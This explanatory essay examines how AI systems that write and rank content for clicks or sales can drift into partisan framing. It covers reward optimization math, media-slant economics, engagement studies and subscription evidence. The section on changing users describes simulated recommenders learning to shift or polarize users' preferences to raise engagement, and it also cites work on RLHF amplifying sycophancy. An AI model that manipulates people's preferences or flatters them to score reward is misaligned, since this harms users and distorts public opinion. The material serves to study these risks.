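# Political influence as a side effect of AI content optimized for clicks and sales

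## What the question is and how content is optimized for clicks

AI systems write advertisements, headlines and posts, choose which of them each person sees, and adjust both according to what people click on or buy. Companies generally run these systems to get attention or sales. The content can still affect politics if the wording that gets the most clicks happens to favour one political side or attack the other. Political influence from a system or operator with a non-political goal is *side-effect influence*, as opposed to *intended persuasion*, which is content that someone makes to change political views or votes.

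Suppose a shop that sells work jackets asks a language model for ten versions of an advertisement and shows each version to 10,000 people. A version about the stitching gets 100 clicks. A version that opens by blaming the Democrats for closed American factories gets 160. The shop's software moves the remaining budget to that version and prompts the model for ten more like it. Nobody typed a political instruction, but the advertisement now has a *partisan framing*, which is a choice of words or facts that favours one political side. Click counts don't measure whether this framing changes anyone's politics.

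### The optimization loop

The shop has completed one round of a process that publishers carried out by hand before language models could write usable copy. Publishers wrote several variants, showed them to comparable groups of people, measured the response, kept the winner and used it to help write the next batch.

The news site Upworthy left a large public record of optimizing headlines for clicks by hand. Its staff tested several headlines on the same article, and Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used its tests from 2013 to 2015 to study what readers click. In one test, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" got clicks on 1.20% of views, while a headline about Batman's PTSD, with the same article and picture, got clicks on 0.27%. Jung and An picked the two headlines from each test whose click rates differed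 most clearly, so a typical gap is smaller, but wording alone can clearly change click rates a good deal.

Language models make the first step of the loop, writing alternative versions, easier. Meta's advertising software suggests rewrites of an advertiser's sentence. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a bookstore that enters an invitation to spend the weekend with a new book and then picks from a list of alternatives. Meta (2026) told investors that 9 million small businesses use at least one of its AI ad-making tools.

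Once the variants exist, the operator must decide how much traffic to use to find the best one. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that Yahoo's front page used to show each headline to an equal share of readers for a fixed period, then show the winner to everyone. The paper proposes a *multi-armed bandit* instead, an algorithm that moves traffic toward the leading headline during the test. In the paper's evaluation, which used past click data and simulated responses, the algorithm gained 3.69% more clicks. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) adds a language model's predictions to this type of algorithm, so that it can account for a headline's expected appeal before anyone has clicked on it.

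The process becomes a feedback loop when the best-performing versions shape the next batch. An operator can do this by re-prompting, which changes the model's instructions but not the model itself. *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing* (2025) describes software that builds prompts around the user's profile and context, and reports that the optimized prompts raised click-through rate by an average of 7.3%.

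The alternative is to retrain the model. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with a *simulated audience* of language models playing readers, customers or voters. Their model wrote two versions of a message from the same starting material, such as a product description. Twenty simulated people with different biographies read both and chose one. The researchers kept only the version the majority chose and trained the model to write more like it. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

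Advertisers can now get much of this as a product. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta has promised a tool that identifies which advertisements perform well, generates new ones from them and tests those. The process need not be fully automatic. In the text tool that Jiang and colleagues describe, an advertiser has to select a variation before the public sees it.

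### Clicks, sales and the models that predict them

The two jacket advertisements had *click-through rates* (clicks divided by the number of times each version appeared) of 1.0% and 1.6%. Clicks are one form of *engagement*, which means measured reactions such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The shop cares about *conversions*, the actions a seller ultimately wants, such as purchases or subscriptions. It uses clicks as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity optimized in place of the actual goal.

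Sellers use a proxy mostly for statistical reasons. Jiang and colleagues used click-through rate because conversions are so rare that the conversion rate is a far noisier signal. Suppose that 3 of the 100 people who clicked on the stitching version bought a jacket, and 2 of the 160 who clicked on the partisan one. The gap of 60 clicks is almost four times its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. The gap of one sale is less than half its standard error. The shop therefore learns with some confidence which version draws more clicks, but almost nothing about which sells more jackets. It could settle on the partisan version even if that version sold fewer.

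Waiting for real people to react to every draft is slow, so developers often train a *reward model*, a model that predicts how well a text will score and that they then use to train another model. The training data are commonly pairs of texts with a known winner. The reward model assigns each text a score r, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the past results as well as possible:

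P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores imply even odds, and a lead of one point implies a 73% chance of winning.

*Reinforcement learning* uses those scores as rewards. The writing model produces a text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the writing model's parameters to make high-scoring texts more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Meta, which trained an ad-writing model on clicks in this way, also subtracted a penalty for length. The reward has no separate term for political slant, so training will tend to increase slanted wording if it goes along with higher predicted clicks and remove it if it goes along with lower ones.

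Reinforcement learning was used to optimize ad text before the current generation of models. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey, described it as a widely used way to improve ad performance. Chatbot developers use similar methods. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on chat models in public use whose developers trained classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions to pick examples for further training.

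A simpler method skips the click data and asks a model for something engaging, but the results can be very different. Jung and An asked a model with 8 billion parameters which of two headlines readers would click, and it was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on click records, the same model was right 86.5% of the time. The untrained model favored headlines with question marks, which drew fewer clicks. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which draws on 1.17 million answers from three platforms, found a related error in which models that aim for high engagement put more weight on explicit logical presentation than real users' reactions justify. Training on behaviour does not always give an advantage, though. For news clicks, Jung and An found that a larger commercial model did about as well as the trained one when both had the reader's history, and no method that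 used only text predicted watch time much better than chance. Their headline data also come from a single publisher more than a decade ago.

When researchers ask a model only for engaging text and it writes something partisan, the experiment shows that the model associates partisan text with engagement, but readers may not actually find such text more engaging.

### Ranking, delivering and writing

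Optimization for attention happens in three places. The oldest on social media is *ranking*, where software orders existing posts. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) traces part of the concern about such systems to their being designed for engagement or revenue rather than broader measures of welfare. Critics usually accuse them of *amplification*, which means showing a kind of content more often than a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed, would.

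Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation for developers describes a feature that tests different combinations of the images and texts an advertiser supplies. The platform also decides who sees which version. Meta now uses language models to "predict the best ad for each person", according to its finance chief, Susan Li, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI*. Two people can therefore see the same product framed differently without the advertiser planning it.

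Ranking and delivery systems can only select from existing content, so they can promote a divisive post only if somebody has written one. Generating new text removes this limit. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) notes that recommenders can offer only what their catalogues contain. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (2025) contrasts these systems with open-ended generation, which has its own risks, such as invented items and unsafe content. For example, a generator can write an advertisement that blames a political party for closed factories even if no jacket seller has ever written one, then test it and write a sharper version.

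Ranking content and generating it overlap. Human writers notice which posts a feed ranks highly and produce more like them, so ranking also leads to new content, but more slowly. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes the boundary between selecting and creating as progressively blurring, with personalized headlines based on a reader's click history as one example. Even so, generation changes what a researcher has to measure. An audit of a ranked feed can compare it with the same posts in chronological order, but newly generated text has no such baseline. The nearest substitute is the text the operator started from, or what the model writes without the instruction to engage readers.

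### Slanted text and polarized people

Partisan framing and *out-group hostility*, which is content that attacks or belittles the opposing political group, are properties of a text, while polarization usually refers to a property of a population. *Issue polarization*, which much of the literature calls ideological polarization, is distance between people's positions on policy. Surveys measure it with questions on policy or ideology, according to *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026). *Affective polarization* is dislike of the people on the other side. Surveys measure it with "feeling thermometers", on which respondents rate how warmly they feel toward a group, or with questions about willingness to mix with the group's members. According to *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025), most scholars also count warmth toward one's own party as part of affective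 polarization, while some count only the dislike. For content that attacks opponents, the dislike matters most.

Disagreement on issues and animosity between political groups need not move together. In the formal model of *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025), wider disagreement around the boundary between two political groups always brings more animosity, but animosity can also rise without it. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that on one online platform, comments written with AI help shifted toward the political stance of whatever they replied to, and issue polarization rose on balance. Discussion also became more civil, including in comments that people wrote unaided. This complicates the model's claim that wider disagreement always brings more animosity, but does not refute it, because civility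 in comments is only a rough measure of how voters feel about each other. The finding does mean that a study of one kind of polarization cannot substitute for a study of the other.

*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) adds to the confusion by using "polarization" to mean the degree of political slant in a news article. Its results are about partisan framing, and a more slanted article may or may not move its readers' political views further apart.

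### What the operator knew

People can produce the same partisan advertisement with or without a political goal. In one of El and Zou's experiments, the model writes campaign statements for a candidate and simulated votes decide which statement wins, so the optimization target is political success. In their other two experiments, the target is sales or social media engagement, and any political content would be incidental.

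An *indifferent operator* has no such goal but knowingly publishes partisan material because it pays, without caring which side gains. So-called "ghost creator" channels are the suspected example. An *unaware operator* does not know that the content has become partisan. Cheng and colleagues show how easily this could happen in a newsroom. When an editor asks a language model to make a moderately left-leaning article more engaging, it can come back extremely left-leaning, and the editor may check only whether the prose is livelier.

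Side-effect influence covers both indifferent and unaware operators, and it is often impossible to tell them apart from the available evidence. The jacket shop's owner was indifferent if they read the winning advertisement and did not care about its politics, and unaware if they looked only at the click-through rates, but the public record shows the same text, clicks and spending in both cases. Requiring a person to approve each variation is of limited help, because someone can read a line without recognizing it as partisan, particularly when it matches their own views. Internal messages would settle many cases, but outsiders rarely see them. Running opposite slants for different audiences would suggest that an operator knows what sells and does not mind which side it helps. Leaving an advertisement up after a customer complains about its politics would also suggest indifference, since the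 operator has by then been told about the slant.

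## Why rewarding attention can select partisan content

The jacket shop's software favoured a partisan advertisement because people clicked on it. A short formula shows when this happens in general and roughly how large the change will be.

### Reward as a weight on existing text

Let y be a text, such as one version of an advertisement, and let π₀(y) be the probability that a model writes it before training. The reward r(y) is the text's predicted clicks. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that make this quantity as large as possible:

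average of r under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

The second term is the penalty for drifting from the original model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero if they are the same. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the price of drifting, so a small β allows large changes. The best solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

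where exp is the exponential function and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives a short proof. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. In this idealized solution, the trained model writes the same texts as before in different proportions. If one text scores higher than another by β, training makes it about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the other, as it used to be.

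Now let f(y) be 1 if a text has partisan framing and 0 if it does not, so that the average of f is the partisan share of the output. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training changes such an average. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem holds for any bounded feature of a text. To first order, which means when optimization is weak and β is large,

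change in the average of f ≈ Cov(f, r) / β

Cov(f, r) is the covariance between the feature f and the reward r across the original model's texts. If f records whether a text is partisan, the covariance equals p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the share of those texts that are partisan and Δ is the average reward for partisan texts minus the average for the others. If Δ is positive, the partisan share rises even though the objective has no political term.

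Training can make a model more partisan even if partisanship doesn't cause the clicks. If angry wording attracts readers, and the model's partisan drafts are also its angriest, training will increase both anger and partisanship. The effect depends on the starting model, because if it never writes partisan text, p(1 − p) is zero and reweighting its outputs cannot make them partisan. The covariance can also differ between audiences. A system that writes separately for liberals and conservatives could make each group's text more partisan in opposite directions without changing the average left-right slant.

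### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the jacket shop's variants are partisan and that these get 20% more clicks per view than the others. The software gives each variant exposure in proportion to the clicks it got in the previous round. The ratio of partisan to non-partisan exposure starts at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. The partisan share of exposure therefore rises to 38% after five rounds and 61% after ten. If partisan variants got 10% fewer clicks per view instead, their share would fall to about 8% after ten rounds.

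| Clicks on partisan variants, compared with the others | Start | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more | 20% | 23% | 38% | 61% |
| 10% fewer | 20% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| 10% fewer for nine in ten, 50% more for the tenth | 20% | 19% | 24% | 60% |

This is the exponential formula again, with the logarithm of the click rate as the reward and β equal to one divided by the number of rounds. The first-order approximation gives a rise of 2.9 percentage points per round, which is close to the true rise of 3.1 in the first round. After ten rounds, however, it gives 29 points, while the true rise is 41.

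The approximation fails worse in the last row. Partisan variants get 4% fewer clicks on average, so their share falls at first, but the few hits among them gain exposure every round and eventually dominate. Shapira and colleagues show that strong optimization can reverse the direction of change in this way, because the exponential puts more and more weight on the highest scores in each group. A researcher who measures only the average click gap could therefore get the direction of change wrong for a heavily optimized system.

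The calculation leaves out new variants and reader fatigue, which might shrink the advantage as people see the same attack again. It also assumes gradual reallocation, whereas a shop that generates ten versions and keeps only the best one selects more strongly in a single step. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance result for this procedure, using a text's rank among the model's outputs instead of the exponential.

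They also checked the predicted direction on real models. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring answer from larger sets increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. This supports the mechanism for sycophancy, but the experiment did not measure partisan framing.

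### Why readers might reward slant

Economists had asked why a profit-seeking publisher would slant the news well before language models existed. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, start from readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed. A newspaper learns some facts, d, and chooses how far to slant them. Readers hold a belief b and dislike news that is far from it, with strength φ. They also dislike slant as such, with strength χ. If all readers share the same belief, the most profitable report is

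φ/(φ + χ) × b + χ/(φ + χ) × d

When the two strengths are equal, the newspaper reports the halfway point between the facts and what its readers already think. If φ is zero, meaning readers only want information, it reports the facts unaltered. A newspaper can slant a story without stating anything false. In the paper's example, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, and one newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" while another runs "Turnaround in Sight", each with an expert and photograph to match.

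Competition does not reduce slant in this model. Two newspapers with like-minded readers slant exactly as much as a monopolist would, but charge less. When readers disagree, the newspapers split them, and each slants toward a point 1.5 times as extreme as the belief of its most extreme reader. They do this because newspapers that differ more have less need to undercut each other on price.

That extreme result may not apply to advertisements and free posts, which have no cover price. A company that generates a version for every audience is more like a monopolist who owns two newspapers, a case the paper mentions in a footnote. Such an owner would slant each newspaper to suit its readers, but not beyond the most extreme of them. The owner would still publish partisan content on both sides, even without having any political views.

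An outlet can gain from slanting its reports even if its readers care only about the truth. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models readers who cannot tell directly how good a source is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports sound plausible. For example, a reader might think that a claim is 70% likely to be true, and that an outlet is equally likely to be always right or right 80% of the time. If the outlet reports honestly, confirming the claim raises the reader's confidence that it is the always-right kind from 50% to 53%, while denying the claim lowers that confidence to 44%. A less accurate outlet therefore has a reason to withhold evidence against the claim.

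The two models imply different remedies. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition can reduce bias because a rival may expose a false report, and bias should also be small where readers soon learn the truth. They note that local sports columnists do not excessively favour the home team when forecasting results. That check looks weak for the jacket advertisement, because nothing like a match result will settle whether the Democrats closed the factories, and the shop records the click long before anyone could look into the claim.

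Both models give reason to expect that more slanted content will tend to earn more reward, but only when the slant matches what the reader already believes. A partisan advertisement shown to a mixed audience could lose as many customers as it gains.

### When likes and shares set the ranking

Catering explains why people click on content from their own side, but not why a ranking system would favour extreme content over moderate content when most people hold moderate views. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) offers an explanation that depends on who shares content.

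In the model, people and news items have positions on a line with the truth in the middle, and most are near the truth. People tend to click on items from their own side and items near the top of the ranking. After reading an item, they may like or share it, but only if it is close to their own view. People with extreme views are more likely to like or share. The platform ranks items by popularity, where a click counts as 1 and a like or share adds η, a weight the platform chooses.

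In the long run, the number of clicks on items at position y is proportional to

(1 + η × h(y)) × s(y)

where s(y) is how common such items are and h(y) is how many likes and shares they tend to attract. As in the formula for the trained model, existing content is multiplied by a weight that grows with reward. Extreme users share more, so h(y) is highest away from the centre, and raising η moves clicks toward both extremes. This rests on an approximation about how popularity translates into rank, which the paper's simulations support.

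A higher η increases engagement, misinformation and polarization together. Misinformation here means the average distance between what people read and the truth, and polarization the distance between what the two sides read, so neither measures anyone's attitudes. In a simulation that raised η from 0 to 100, misinformation rose from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarization from 1.8 to 2.8. Giving each side its own ranking increases engagement and polarization further but has little effect on misinformation.

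The result reverses if moderates are as willing to share as extremists. Most people are moderates, so they produce most of the shares, and a higher η brings clicks closer to the truth while still raising engagement. Germano and colleagues think this case fits entertainment and sport, while the harmful case fits political news. An advertisement for jackets might fit either case, depending on who responds to it.

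In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to give more weight to shares and reactions. In surveys, Italians who used the internet to form political opinions then became 4.6 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the political centre, relative to those who did not (the sample average before the change was 36%). Their affective polarization also rose, by about 0.12 standard deviations. In the United States, the share of Facebook users who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by about 7 points relative to users of other social media (the average was 19%).

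These comparisons are suggestive, but the Italian survey did not record who used Facebook, and the American one has only three waves before the change and three after. Either group's attitudes could have changed for other reasons. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that randomized experiments on Facebook in 2020 found no significant change in attitudes, and suggest that three months may have been too short.

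### Changing users instead of catering to them

The explanation so far assumes that the audience's tastes are fixed, but a system that shows people content may also change what they like, which gives it a second way to score well. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks. It can score better by improving its predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. This can happen because individuals' interests change or because some kinds of people leave.

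An incentive to cause such shifts can exist without affecting what a system learns. If training considers only the next click, it doesn't reward the system for making later clicks more likely. Krueger and colleagues found that changing the training method can remove this protection even if the goal stays the same. They trained a toy news recommender normally, then added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst of 20 copies with copies of the best. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The simulation assumed that articles change people's interests, so it doesn't measure how strongly they do so in reality.

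*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-term training of recommenders on simulated users. The researchers deliberately made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could gain by moving others toward those tastes. The long-term recommender earned an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one, and pushed users much more strongly toward a single region of tastes. Scored by users' initial tastes, the same choices earned the long-term recommender −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99, so the original users would have liked little of what they ended up choosing. A version with a penalty for shifting tastes scored 6.21 on this measure, but its engagement score fell to 5.28.

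*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation assumes that seeing the opposing side's content makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's. With left-wing users, the trained system first identified their leaning, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. For roughly the second half of the recommendations, it showed them left-wing articles, which they had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not use this strategy on centrists. A simple rule that tried sources at random and then stuck with the most popular one earned similar rewards, so high engagement did not require polarizing anyone, but repeated training runs still produced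 the polarizing strategy.

By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a system engages in *user tampering* if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect users' preferences. Catering is not tampering, because it would occur in that world too. The two should also look different in the data. Catering favours partisan content that wins clicks now, while tampering can favour content that gets fewer clicks now but leads to more later. If a shop scores each advertisement by its immediate clicks, its software is rewarded for catering but not directly for tampering. The advertisements might still change people's views, since even the short-sighted recommender of Carroll and colleagues shifted its users' tastes somewhat.

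All three studies used simulated users whose preferences the researchers had made changeable. They therefore show that the incentive is possible and that standard algorithms can learn to act on it, but not that any deployed system does.

### What would make the argument fail

The argument holds only if partisan framing correlates positively with reward. If the correlation is negative, the share of partisan content falls, and if there is no correlation, weak optimization leaves the share roughly unchanged. The sign has to be measured, and it may differ between clicks, shares and purchases, or between news and jacket ads.

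The effect also depends on what the system optimizes. Suppose partisan content gets 20% more clicks but advertisers, who often prefer to avoid politics, pay 20% less per click. Revenue per view is then 4% lower. Over ten rounds, a system that optimizes revenue would reduce the proportion of partisan content from 20% to about 14%, while one that optimizes clicks would raise it to 61%. Germano and colleagues allow for advertisers' distaste in a footnote, and expect it to lower the weight a platform puts on shares, though not to the level that would be best for users.

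A developer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward of every partisan text. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops a feature from increasing. But applying the penalty requires a reliable detector, and they warn that selective framing is hard to tell from neutrality. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to write the slant that the detector misses.

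Rewarding loyalty instead of clicks could discourage crude partisan bait, but if partisans turn out to be the most loyal customers, it could still favour making people more partisan. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that even biased readers dislike blatant slant in the long run, which gives a publisher that depends on renewals a reason to hold back. But a system trained on long-term engagement is also rewarded for changing its users in ways that keep them engaged, an incentive that training on short-term results hides.

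## What readers click, share and pay for

Whether optimization adds or removes partisan wording depends on how that wording correlates with reward. Publishers and politicians produced a large record of this correlation before AI wrote any of their text. In that record, hostile wording seems to be linked most strongly to more shares, less strongly to more clicks, and possibly to fewer subscriptions.

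### Sharing

For *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden collected about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to liberals or conservatives, using lists of politicians' names and terms such as "left-wing". They estimated how shares and retweets varied with these counts, controlling for the account's number of followers and whether the post had a link or a picture.

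On average, each additional word about the opposing side was associated with 67% higher odds of a post being shared or retweeted. The increase ranged from 29% for conservative outlets on Twitter to 180% for Republican members of Congress on Twitter. Words about the writer's own side had a weaker and less consistent association, ranging from a 25% decrease to a 37% increase. For liberal outlets on Facebook, each additional word about conservatives was also associated with more than three times as many "angry" reactions.

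These figures don't measure how much a writer would gain by adding an opponent's name. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet announced Donald Trump's impeachment. It counts as out-group language because it names Trump, but it insults nobody, and people may have shared it because the event was important. The accounts were also openly political, so their followers had chosen to hear about politics, unlike a jacket shop's customers.

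Brady and colleagues (2017) found that, in Twitter debates on contentious topics, each word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets, according to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*. Rathje and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data, with increases of 10–17% for news outlets and roughly 5–10% for members of Congress. Both studies are observational, so they don't show that the words caused the sharing.

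Later work mostly supports the finding about opponents. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that people were more likely to share negative political articles if they were about the opposing side, but the effect of negativity varied between news sites and platforms. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined partisan accounts around the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race eight days later. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became a much better predictor right after each event. A system that keeps retraining on engagement could therefore change what it favours within days.

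### Clicking

Upworthy's headline tests are better evidence of cause and effect, because the site meant to assign readers to the competing headlines at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. The researchers registered their hypotheses before they received the main data. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, which would take the average rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. Each positive word lowered the rate by 1.0%.

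Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, reported that a caching fault had probably disrupted random assignment in 22% of the tests, all between June 2013 and January 2014. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. Their results may still partly reflect other differences between headlines, because Upworthy randomized whole headlines and not single words. An editor who wrote "awful" into a headline may have changed other parts of it too.

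The click data also differed from the sharing data in politically relevant ways. Words associated with anger had no clear effect on clicks, while moral words and words associated with fear reduced them. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people share in public, where they have a reputation and a group identity to maintain, but click in private. If so, training on shares would reward moral outrage more than training on clicks would.

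Negative words are not necessarily partisan. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing hostility between groups, using 43,932 headlines from the same archive. Negativity about out-groups raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about in-groups. In the jacket shop calculation, a 14.1% advantage would raise the partisan share of exposure from 20% to about 48% after ten rounds, while a 2.3% advantage would raise it only to 24%.

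But Upworthy was known for clickbait, and its results on negative wording do not seem to generalize. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combined more than 150,000 headline experiments on 398 news platforms around the world and found that negative wording had no average effect on engagement. The effect varied widely between platforms, which the paper attributes to differences in what their audiences want. In its controlled experiments, people looking for credible news tended to see negative headlines as manipulative and became less interested in reading them, while the same wording could make a headline more appealing to people who wanted entertainment. The analysis of the 398 platforms did not directly test hostility toward a political out-group.

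Even different measures of attention can give different results. In *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged*, Berger, Moe and Schweidel (2023) studied what keeps people reading once they have started. Their simulation suggests that angry and anxious content holds attention, and they warn that algorithms trained to maximize sustained attention may recommend more of it. Upworthy's data don't give a similar reason to expect more fear or anger from a system trained on clicks.

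### Paying

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured how closely the language of US daily newspapers resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress, to test whether newspapers cater to their readers' politics. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity explained far less. This supports the catering explanation, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained and provides little evidence about whether a newspaper would gain subscribers by becoming more heated.

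Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, followed the same readers from attention to payment. Their data cover 119,913 registered users of a major European newspaper over 40 weeks in the late 2010s, including a national election. The newspaper had politically diverse readers and charged about $35 a month. Its editors chose nearly everything on the site and did not use algorithms to test headlines.

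Yan and Miller measured the slant of all 62,801 articles in two ways. They trained a classifier on speeches in the country's parliament and used it to label each article as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, according to how closely its language resembled each side's rhetoric. Because this method can mislabel an article that quotes a politician to refute them, they also had a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge each article as a whole, as a reader might. It gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for economic policy, globalization, the environment and "affective" content, meaning us-versus-them language. On the affective scale, a neutral report on a policy debate would score 1, and an article that set "elites" against "ordinary citizens" would score 5. Only 4.8% of articles scored 4 or more on this scale. The affective scores were almost unrelated to the other three, so heated articles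 were not consistently left- or right-wing.

### Separating the reader from the reading

Yan and Miller used *instrumental variables* to estimate how reading heated articles affects subscriptions. Comparing people who read many such articles with people who read few would not isolate this effect, because keen followers of politics probably read more of everything and are more likely to subscribe anyway. An instrument changes how many heated articles a person reads but has no other effect on whether they subscribe. If one exists, a researcher can divide the resulting change in subscriptions by the change in reading to estimate the effect of one more article.

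The first instrument uses changes in what the newspaper published. Yan and Miller recorded which topics each person read in weeks 2 to 13, then held this mix fixed. Suppose one reader's mix was 80% politics and another's was 20%. If the share of politics articles with us-versus-them language rises from 5% to 15% one week, the first reader's expected exposure rises by 8 percentage points and the second's by 2. Yan and Miller then test whether the first reader's behaviour changes more. Economists call this a *Bartik* or *shift-share* instrument. The instrument would fail if the same events that made coverage more heated also drew politics readers to the site for other reasons. Yan and Miller ran several checks for this. In one, people who read no polarizing articles generally did not respond to the changes in supply.

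Yan and Miller used the election as their second instrument. About a quarter of registered users lived abroad, mostly in a neighbouring country that shared the language but had no election at the time. Users at home and abroad saw essentially the same site, so Yan and Miller compared how each group's behaviour changed in the election week and the week after.

| Effect of one more click per week on a strongly us-versus-them article | Changes in supply | Election |
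|---|---|---|
| Time on site | 11.6% more | No clear change |
| Chance of subscribing that week | No clear change | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Chance that a subscriber leaves that week | No clear change | Higher, by an uncertain amount |

The two columns describe different readers in different weeks, so the table doesn't show that the same people read for longer and then refused to pay. The gain in time on site is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Readers opened more articles but did not visit the site on more days.

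In the supply comparison, the estimated gain in subscriptions was 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.1. Yan and Miller treat this as a precise finding of no effect, but it is better described as a failure to find a gain. Only 0.63% of users without a subscription bought one in a typical week, so a gain of 0.2 points would raise that rate by nearly a third.

In the supply comparison, right-leaning language raised time on site by about 8% per click, while left-leaning language lowered it by about 14%. Neither effect is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and ideological content as scored by Gemini had no clear effect on time. If the effects are real, a system trained to maximize time on this site would have moved its content to the right without anyone intending it.

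### A fall larger than the base rate

The election estimate cannot be literally true of an average reader. If 0.63% of people normally subscribe in a week, a drop of 1.6 percentage points from one more click would make the probability of subscribing negative.

The figure is the fall in subscriptions divided by the rise in clicks. The election led to about 0.15 additional clicks on strongly us-versus-them articles per home reader per week, and reduced the chance of subscribing by about 0.24 percentage points. For 10,000 readers, that means 1,500 more clicks and 24 fewer subscriptions, and 24 divided by 1,500 is 1.6%. The usual number of subscriptions is about 63, so a loss of 24 is large but possible. The estimated subscription rate falls below zero only because the method extends this small change in a straight line to one extra click per reader, far more than the 0.15 the election produced.

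The estimate also applies specifically to people who read more of these articles because of the election. If they were already close to subscribing, their normal subscription rate could be well above 0.63%. If it were 3%, for example, a fall of 1.6 points would leave 1.4%. Yan and Miller's 95% confidence interval is wide in any case, corresponding to a loss of roughly 6 to 42 subscriptions per 10,000 readers.

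Dividing by 0.15 also magnifies errors. If free election coverage elsewhere reduced the newspaper's subscriptions by 10 per 10,000 readers, the method would wrongly attribute that loss to the heated articles, adding about 0.7 percentage points to the estimated harm per click. Yan and Miller consider this explanation and point out that home readers used the site more during the election. That is somewhat reassuring, but people can read more free articles and still see less reason to pay.

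The election also can't show which kind of content put people off, because it increased the reading of several kinds of political article at once. Yan and Miller ran a separate calculation for each kind. With the same controls, every calculation divides the same fall in subscriptions by the additional clicks on one kind of article. The estimated harm per click is 0.9 percentage points for right-leaning language and 5.3 for articles that favour growth over the environment, mainly because the election raised clicks on the second kind by less. The safest conclusion is that subscriptions fell among home readers while they were reading more heated and right-leaning political coverage.

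### Which number the company optimizes

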